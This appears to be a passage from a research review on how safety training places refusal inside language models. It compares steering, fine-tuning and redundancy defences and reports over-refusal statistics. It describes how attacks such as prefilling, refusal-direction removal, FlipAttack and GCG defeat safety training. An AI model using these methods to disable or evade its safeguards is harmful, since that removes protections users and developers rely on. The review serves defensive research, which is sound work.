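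Guo and colleagues had expected this, because methods that measure effects on the output tend to pick out the components that extract and format an answer, and editing those can leave the fact itself in place. A search for refusal could go wrong in the same way. The components with the largest effect on words like "I'm sorry" may be the ones that produce those words, even if the error behind a jailbreak or a false refusal occurs much earlier.

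In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) decided in advance where a model would store information. They taught models with 1 and 7 billion parameters the personal details of invented people, divided into groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Current unlearning methods stopped the models from revealing the details, but they were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple method restricted to the assigned weights erased the details much more robustly. However, the experiment guaranteed that there was a right place to edit by putting different groups' details into separate weights, and ordinary safety training doesn't guarantee this for refusal.

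Causal tracing has an uneven record. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the sentence. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that tracing results correlated strongly with the best layers to edit in one model (0.98) but only weakly in another (0.33). Tracing was a useful guide for models that process speech in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026). These more favourable results seem to concern averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues examined individual facts, so the findings may not conflict. It is sensible to treat evidence about location as one input when choosing which weights to change, as *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) does for removing knowledge.

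### Three ways to train refusal

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* directly examines where refusal is located. Nguyen and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. They used plain supervised fine-tuning; reasoning fine-tuning, which adds reasoning about whether the request is safe before each answer; and ORPO, a form of preference optimisation.

Both kinds of fine-tuning used the same 20,000 prompts, of which 16,000 were harmless and 4,000 came from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO requires a good and a bad answer to each prompt, so it used 11,179 prompts built from BeaverTails instead. That set is too small to include the 16,000 harmless prompts, so some of ORPO's results may be due to its training data rather than the method.

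| Model | Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Harmless requests refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Reasoning fine-tuning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
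| | Reasoning fine-tuning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | Reasoning fine-tuning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Adding reasoning reduced over-refusal in all three models and almost eliminated it in Gemma. The prompts and training settings were the same, so the content of the training answers made the difference. Protection improved on StrongREJECT, especially in Llama and Gemma, but changed much less on the disguised requests in WildJailbreak. Reasoning also seems to have made Gemma less capable. In later steering tests, it scored 40% to 44% on a sample of MMLU questions, compared with 53% to 55% after plain fine-tuning.

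### Attention heads and MLPs

To find what causes refusal inside each model, Nguyen and colleagues used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They replaced a layer's or component's activation on the harmful prompt with its activation on the harmless one, and measured the effect as

Δ = (L_patched − L_harmful) / (L_harmless − L_harmful)

where L is the score of the likeliest refusal token minus that of the likeliest compliance token. Suppose L is 4 on the harmful prompt, −2 on the harmless one and 1 after the replacement. Then Δ = (1 − 4)/(−2 − 4) = 0.5, so the replacement takes the model halfway to its behaviour on the harmless prompt. A negative Δ means that the component was holding refusal back.

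Whole-layer effects peaked late in the network after every kind of training, but the components that produced them differed. In Llama, the strongest component after plain fine-tuning was an attention head in layer 30 that suppressed refusal (−0.33). After reasoning fine-tuning, it was an MLP in the last layer that promoted refusal (+0.90), and after ORPO, the effect was spread across MLPs.

In Gemma, many components had similar effects on refusal, between +0.24 and +0.47, after both plain fine-tuning and ORPO. The effects were less even after reasoning fine-tuning, with one MLP suppressing refusal (−0.44) and another promoting it (+0.25). In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects under every method.

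MLPs contributed most to refusal in all three trained versions of Qwen, yet over-refusal ranged from 24.0% to 62.4%, which suggests that the type of component is a poor guide to how much a model over-refuses. The search for components covered only the five layers with the largest effects in each model, so it could easily miss an earlier mistake in recognising harm.

Nguyen and colleagues also computed a refusal direction for each model. The directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning fine-tuning. Reasoning may change when the model computes whether to refuse, as well as where. The reasoning-trained Gemma, for instance, begins with reasoning whether or not it goes on to refuse, so it doesn't need to have computed this by the end of the prompt.

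### Steering where the effect is largest

If the layers with the largest causal effects were the best place to intervene, steering them should stop the most attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared these "execution" layers with the five layers where the refusal direction was largest relative to the activations, which they treat as where the model recognises harm. The table shows how many percentage points attack success fell on WildJailbreak.

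| Model and training | Steering recognition layers | Steering execution layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, reasoning fine-tuning | 18.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemma, plain fine-tuning | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen, plain fine-tuning | 28.2 | 10.8 |

As with facts in GPT-J, the layers with the strongest causal effect were not the best place to intervene. But the comparison probably favours the recognition layers, because it used the same steering strength for both sets of layers, and activations grow as they pass through the network. Adding a vector of length 20 changes an activation of length 100 by 20%, but one of length 200 by only 10%. The execution layers were mostly later, so steering changed their activations proportionally less.

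In Qwen, MMLU accuracy collapsed when the team steered the recognition layers but stayed fairly stable when they steered the execution layers. Attack success also differed between the two locations, so these results don't show where steering would reduce accuracy less at the same attack success rate.

Steering a single attention head mostly failed. In Gemma, it barely reduced successful attacks after plain fine-tuning, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to other components compensating. After ORPO, steering one head away from refusal left over-refusal higher than steering whole layers did. Llama kept repeating a single token or the user's question. In one example, it repeated the question even at a steering strength of zero, so the steering vector may not be the only cause.

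Correcting refusal at one head may still be possible despite these failures. Nguyen and colleagues computed their vectors from average activations, which is the standard method. Wang and Veitch found that this method made many heads look useless for controlling truthfulness, even though trained edits at those heads worked well.

### Is there a three-way trade-off?

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method they studied has three desirable properties at once, which they call an alignment trilemma:

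- **Distributed refusal** doesn't depend on a few components that an attacker could disable.
- **Separability** means that steering a model towards safety preserves its capability.
- **Local correctability** means that small, targeted edits can fix the model's safety behaviour.

Their evidence against separability comes mainly from Llama, whose accuracy on 200 MMLU questions collapsed as they steered it towards refusal.

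| Steering strength | Plain fine-tuning | Reasoning fine-tuning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the collapse to an overlap between the features for safety and those for recalling facts. But guessing would score about 25%, so a score of 0% suggests that Llama had stopped giving usable answers. Even before steering, it scored only 28.5% on 200 questions, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Steering disrupted the model's output, but an equally large push in a random direction might have done the same.

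In Gemma, MMLU accuracy stayed stable under whole-layer steering after all three kinds of training, so every version seems to meet the paper's definition of separability. Nguyen and colleagues say ORPO fails this test because it causes over-refusal. But over-refusal is different from a loss of MMLU accuracy, and plain fine-tuning caused more of it than ORPO did in all three models.

ORPO's over-refusal was also partly correctable. Steering Gemma away from refusal lowered the over-refusal rate from 31.2% to 20.4% with a marginal rise in attack success, though this meant editing several whole layers instead of one component. Part of the objection to reasoning fine-tuning is that it makes answers longer and more expensive, which isn't one of the three properties.

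For the trilemma to be real, there would have to be a reason why gaining one property means losing another. Testing three training methods on three models of similar size can show only that those methods fell short. Some of the measurements are also unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same ORPO version of Gemma twice with matched settings, it switched from refusing to answering on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

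### Can an edit erase harm and leave everything else?

Even at the best location, an edit without side effects might be impossible. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* that in a linear setting, an edit can erase harmful concepts without degrading harmless use, but that this is infeasible in the general non-linear setting.

In the linear setting, erasing the concept of harm means that no weighted sum of the activations helps predict whether a request is harmful. For this, each activation must have zero covariance with the harm label. If one number encodes harm and the others are unrelated to it, deleting that number is enough and leaves the rest intact. But a model's later layers can compute more than weighted sums, so they may still recover a concept that no linear classifier can find.

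Suppose a model uses two numbers to represent a request. The first, x₁, is 1 if the user wants to build something and −1 if they want to disable it. The second, x₂, is 1 for a weapon and −1 for a safeguard.

| Request | x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a weapon | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Disable a safeguard | −1 | −1 | 1 | Yes |
| Build a safeguard | 1 | −1 | −1 | No |
| Disable a weapon | −1 | 1 | −1 | No |

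If all four requests are equally common, the average activation is (0, 0) for both harmful and harmless requests, so the difference in means is zero and there is no refusal direction to find. The product x₁x₂ still identifies harm perfectly, and an MLP can compute it. Any edit that fully erased the information about harm would also lose some information about x₁ or x₂, and the model needs both to answer the harmless requests.

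Some non-linear representations don't have this problem. For example, a model could encode harm in the absolute value of a third number, x₃. If x₃ were independent of everything that harmless work uses, deleting it would erase harm without affecting that work. The infeasibility result is therefore best read as ruling out a guarantee for all cases. Whether harm can be erased from a given model without damaging harmless work depends on how that model represents harm.

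Other work on concept erasure supports this reading. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives functions that erase a concept perfectly when the data meet particular conditions. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves that non-linear erasure can be complete under its own assumptions, and gives guarantees about how much other information survives. *MANCE* (Avitan and Goldberg, 2026) takes a more practical approach, restricting edits to the region of activation space that natural inputs occupy. Avitan and Goldberg tested it in 119 settings across text and images, and their best version achieved state-of-the-art non-linear erasure. These results are about concept erasure in general, so they don't establish how well such edits would resist jailbreaks.

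Erasing harm is also a stricter goal than refusing harmful requests. In the example, a model could compute x₁x₂, write the result to a new coordinate and refuse whenever it is positive, leaving x₁ and x₂ available for harmless work. So a patch can preserve harmless work even where complete erasure would disrupt much of it.

Yang and colleagues propose a partly similar remedy. They rewrite the training data so that the model first identifies any unsafe concepts in a request and then decides how to respond. They say this simplifies the boundary between harmful and harmless activations, which makes linear erasure more effective. With several intervention methods and model architectures, training on the rewritten data reduced the success of both familiar attacks and new kinds of jailbreak, and the models still performed well in mathematics and coding.

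The method changes the training answers as well as the activations, so we can't attribute its success to the location of the edit alone. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, reasoning fine-tuning nearly eliminated Gemma's over-refusal without editing its activations. If reasoning gives a model a better feature to base refusal on, the old feature was a poor one, as the wrong-feature form of misplacement predicts. But a developer could then correct the misplacement by changing the training answers, without first finding where the model computes refusal.

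## Does moving or spreading refusal lower the cost of safety training?

Some researchers have tested the effect of changing how a model encodes refusal, by training models to refuse partway through an answer or to refuse without depending on any single direction. If the side effects of safety training come from badly placed refusal, these models should keep more capability, or refuse fewer harmless requests, than ordinary models that resist attacks equally well.

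### Refusal in the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much refusal depends on the opening of an answer. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the base version of the model, which had no safety training, to begin every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. Base models can evidently already continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can succeed by changing only how answers begin.

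Chat models seem to have learned to refuse in this way. The next-token probabilities of safety-trained and base models on harmful answers differed much more over the first few tokens than over later ones. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the model almost never gives the answer on its own. But an attacker who can supply the first token gets the rest 90% of the time. This kind of attack, called prefilling, succeeded more than half the time when the attacker supplied enough harmful tokens.

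*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains this pattern theoretically. Models tend to continue an answer the way they began it, and the paper proves, under its assumptions, that this keeps the training signal weak at late positions. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation therefore mainly change the early tokens, even over many training steps.

### Teaching a model to stop partway

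For their repair, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model was trained to refuse from the first word. Otherwise, the example began with up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then switched abruptly to the refusal. To preserve ordinary behaviour, they also trained the model on its own earlier answers to harmless requests.

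| Test | Original | With recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling attack, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling attack, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG attack | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Trying many sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Answers preferred to an older OpenAI model's | 51.8% | 49.5% |

The repair appears to do little harm here, but these tests don't measure over-refusal. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) later tested recovery training on five models, using 50 harmless XSTest prompts. Llama-3-8B answered 26% of them, down from 98%, and its MT-Bench score fell from 6.4 to 3.8. The share Gemma-2-2B answered fell from 98% to 40%. Gemma-2-9B answered every prompt, but attacks still succeeded against it 39.6% of the time.

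This is weaker evidence against the token-position form of misplacement than it looks, because recovery training doesn't really test it. If that form is right, a model able to stop later should need to refuse less at the start. Recovery training adds a late refusal without relaxing the early one, since half of its harmful examples still teach the model to refuse immediately. A better test would let the model begin answering borderline requests and teach it to stop only when the content became harmful.

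Later researchers have tried other ways to change the timing. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents the training data in stages, which suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference optimisation did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models don't have to be taught to recognise harm late in an answer. The researchers took the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and inserted them partway through a harmful answer. The activations at those tokens clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation became clearer the longer the answer had run.

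*ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the refusal decision early but has the model write an assessment of the request before it replies. Training then changes the model's probabilities throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision. It hardly changes them in the later part of the reply. So a decision made before the reply doesn't have to depend on a stock opening.

*First Token Matters* (2026) makes an even smaller change to models that reason before answering. It trains one new token vector, placed at the end of the prompt, and reports strong results on several safety tests with competitive usefulness. The token's position may help, but so may keeping every other weight fixed.

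### Refusing without the refusal feature

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) started from the finding that jailbreaks weaken the refusal direction. When they restored the direction to its usual strength, most of the previously successful attacks failed, so they trained models to refuse while the direction was missing.

They recomputed the direction every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. In some of the training passes on harmful requests, they removed the direction from the activations at every layer and still trained the model to refuse. They did not change the activations on harmless requests. After training, the model ran with nothing removed.

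The control is unusually good because it used the same requests and answers but never removed the direction. The table averages attack success over GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks.

| Model | Training | Jailbreaks | Direction removed | XSTest answered | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 16.6% | 53.3% | 97.2% | 65.9% | 7.24 |
| | Ordinary refusal training | 16.5% | 50.8% | 96.4% | 65.0% | 6.85 |
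| | With the direction removed | 7.8% | 10.4% | 97.6% | 65.2% | 6.98 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 70.9% | 85.6% | 92.4% | 58.9% | 7.02 |
| | Ordinary refusal training | 41.6% | 70.0% | 88.4% | 58.2% | 6.70 |
| | With the direction removed | 18.4% | 21.1% | 88.4% | 58.2% | 6.94 |
| Gemma-7B | None | 34.8% | 92.8% | 89.2% | 52.0% | 6.60 |
| | Ordinary refusal training | 26.5% | 44.2% | 88.4% | 52.4% | 6.46 |
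| | With the direction removed | 9.2% | 18.8% | 88.7% | 52.4% | 6.53 |

Removing the direction during training cut attack success by more than half relative to the control, with almost the same capability and over-refusal. Capability had little room to improve, since ordinary refusal training had lowered MMLU by less than a point. Both versions also trained on 150 XSTest prompts, which helps explain the low over-refusal.

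The control doesn't fully isolate the effect of the encoding either. Removing the direction makes each harmful example harder, so some of the benefit may come from stronger training. The remaining failures included GCG prompts that led Llama to answer in Italian or slang, which are very unlike the English instructions Yu and colleagues used to compute the direction. Coalson and Hong left the method out of their comparison because it has no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its results.

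Coalson and Hong did test its successor, DeepRefusal, which *Beyond Surface Alignment* introduced. During training, DeepRefusal removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions, and begins some answers with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text. The paper reports about 95% fewer successful attacks with minimal loss of capability. But in Coalson and Hong's tests, Gemma-2-2B answered only 34% of the XSTest prompts after this training, down from 98%.

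Perturbing a model's internal activations during training doesn't necessarily spread refusal out. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) examined a version of Llama-2-7B trained with perturbations to its layer 4 activations. They had expected this to disperse refusal, but two directions explained about 74% of the variance in the differences between activations on harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original model. After they removed each model's own refusal direction, the retrained model refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the original refused 20.4%.

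### Building backup refusal directions

Coalson and Hong try to create redundancy directly. They call ordinary refusal "fail-open", because the model answers if one direction fails, and aim for refusal that is "fail-closed". Their training runs for ten rounds. Each round finds a direction that controls refusal in the current model, removes it along with all the earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse without them. If the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions found so far, the removal is

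h′ = h − QQᵀh

Suppose activations have three numbers and the first round finds the direction (1, 0, 0). Training then sets the first number to zero on harmful requests, so the model has to refuse using the other two. If it learns to use (0, 1, 0), the next round sets the first two numbers to zero, and the model can only use the third to refuse. On harmless requests, training removes nothing, and a penalty keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to the original model's.

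These are averages over five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and six kinds of jailbreak.

| Training | Attack success | XSTest answered | Six benchmarks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 92.4% | 63.4% | 6.6 |
| Recovery training | 11.1% | 58.8% | 55.4% | 4.9 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 61.2% | 62.1% | 5.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% | 62.8% | 5.8 |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 79.6% | 62.9% | 6.3 |

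Fail-closed training gave the best overall trade-off, but it raised the average refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts from 7.6% to 20.4%. Most of the rise came from Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, while Qwen2.5-14B refused slightly less than before. Coalson and Hong emphasise that their models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts, but that figure averages XSTest with ordinary requests, which almost every model answers.

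The comparison with other defences can't show that redundancy caused the advantage, because fail-closed training also uses mostly the model's own answers and includes 200 XSTest prompts. Coalson and Hong's experiments on Gemma-2-2B are more useful because they change one part of the method at a time. When each round removed only the newest direction, attacks succeeded about five times as often, while capability and the share of harmless prompts answered stayed within about three points. As in Yu and colleagues' control, changing how the model encodes refusal mainly improved robustness.

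Over-refusal depended much more on the penalty for changing harmless behaviour. Raising its weight from 0 to 2 increased the share of harmless prompts answered from 40.8% to 94.5%, while attack success rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. A developer can therefore give up a little of the added robustness to get fewer false refusals, so redundancy can indirectly lower the cost of safety training. On Gemma-2-9B, limiting training to small add-on matrices also raised the share of harmless prompts answered, from 86.1% to 94.4%, with similar attack success.

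Coalson and Hong's method did reduce capability when they used the difference in means instead of an optimised direction, with accuracy falling by 5.1 points. They suggest that the simpler estimate overlaps with features needed for other tasks. This fits the shared-feature meaning of misplacement, but the drop is a side effect of removing a direction, which ordinary safety training doesn't do.

### How much does redundancy protect?

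In Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. In the version trained by removing one direction at a time, the rate reached 97%. Jailbreaks weakened the first five directions by 10% to 58%, but no attack fully suppressed all five. The last five were barely active on any prompt, so the model may represent some of its refusal in a non-linear form that this method can't find.

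The protection is incomplete. Removing an optimised direction recomputed from the finished Llama model still led it to give harmful answers to 17% of requests. Prefilling attacks had a success rate of at least 83.5% against the same model, so spreading refusal over more directions had not spread it over more token positions.

Redundancy is also not always necessary for resisting jailbreak prompts. Only 2.0% of jailbreaks succeeded against the version of Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training, yet removing either of two refusal directions led it to answer 37.5% of harmful requests on average. The model still depended heavily on those directions, which an attacker with access to its activations could remove.

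Dependence on one direction can also matter for prompt-based attacks. FlipAttack, which reverses the word order of a request and asks the model to decode it, succeeded 82% of the time against Gemma-2-9B with recovery training. The attack weakened the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction lowered the success rate to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same size lowered it only to 80%.

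### Varied openings and stable rank

Redundancy may also come from more varied training answers. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, using a measure called stable rank. For a matrix M whose rows are activation vectors,

stable rank = ‖M‖²_F / ‖M‖²₂

The stable rank is the total squared length of all the rows divided by the largest amount of that total that lies along any one direction. Four rows equal to (2, 0) have a total squared length of 16, all of it along one direction, so their stable rank is 16/16 = 1. If two of them become (0, 2), the total is still 16, but no direction contains more than 8, so the stable rank is 16/8 = 2. Removing one direction could erase everything in the first case but at most half in the second.

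Labunets applies the same measure to the first tokens of the training refusals, treating each different token as its own direction. The stable rank is the number of refusals divided by the number that begin with the most common token. If twelve refusals all begin with "I", the stable rank is 12/12 = 1. If six begin with "I", three with "Sorry" and three with "Unfortunately", it is 12/6 = 2. If four different tokens each begin three refusals, it is 12/3 = 4.

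Each refusal's training signal pushes the final activation towards the vector for that refusal's first token. If every refusal begins the same way, the activations are all pushed in nearly the same direction. In the finished OLMo model, the differences between harmful activations and the harmless average had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3, although each activation has 2,048 dimensions.

To test the effect of varied openings, Labunets trained the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals that began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. Each comparison used the earliest version of the model that refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings raised the stable rank of the activations, and removing the refusal direction suppressed fewer refusals.

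The experiment isolates the effect of wording well, but it covers one small model and one attack, and it doesn't measure capability or over-refusal. Using several refusal statements reduced false refusals in *Refuse without Refusal*, so varied openings might both make models more robust and reduce over-refusal. A single experiment would have to measure both effects to confirm this.

### Are later corrections harder?

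Redundancy that stops an attacker from removing refusal could also stop a developer from adjusting it. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, trained three models on long refusals that describe the topic, decline, and explain why. The training lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. With the refusal direction removed, the retrained Llama-2-7B still refused 92.7% of harmful requests, compared with 20.7% for the original model.

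The same edit did more damage to the retrained model, lowering its MMLU score from 46.4% to 41.8%, while the original model's score fell from 47.5% to 46.8%. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that refusal had become more intertwined with general abilities. That may be right, but they chose whichever direction suppressed refusal most while keeping at least 70% of answers coherent. In a model that is hard to edit, this rule could favour directions that do more damage. The loss also varied between models, from half a point in Qwen2.5-3B to 5.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

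*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) presents a method that hides the refusal signal instead of spreading it. The method rewrites the signal as random patterns and adjusts the weights that read it, so that the model should behave as before. On Llama-3-8B, this raised the refusal score after an attack by only 2.16 points and lowered the MMLU score by less than half a point. On Gemma-2-9B, the refusal score rose by 14.7 points, but the MMLU score fell further.

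Small edits that weaken refusal do become less effective in these models, which is part of the three-way trade-off that Nguyen and colleagues propose. A developer trying to remove a false refusal might have to correct several redundant directions, since any one of them could still trigger it. Strengthening refusal remains easy. Adding any one of three directions to Coalson and Hong's Llama model made it refuse more than 90% of harmless requests.

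Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned their recovery-trained model on summarisation, database queries and school mathematics, and it learned all three about as well as the original did. It also kept more of its safety. After the summarisation training, it gave harmful answers to 2.1% of harmful requests, compared with 23.4% for the original. Fine-tuning the recovery-trained model on 100 harmful examples still raised its rate to 55.2%, so retraining could largely undo even the deeper refusal.
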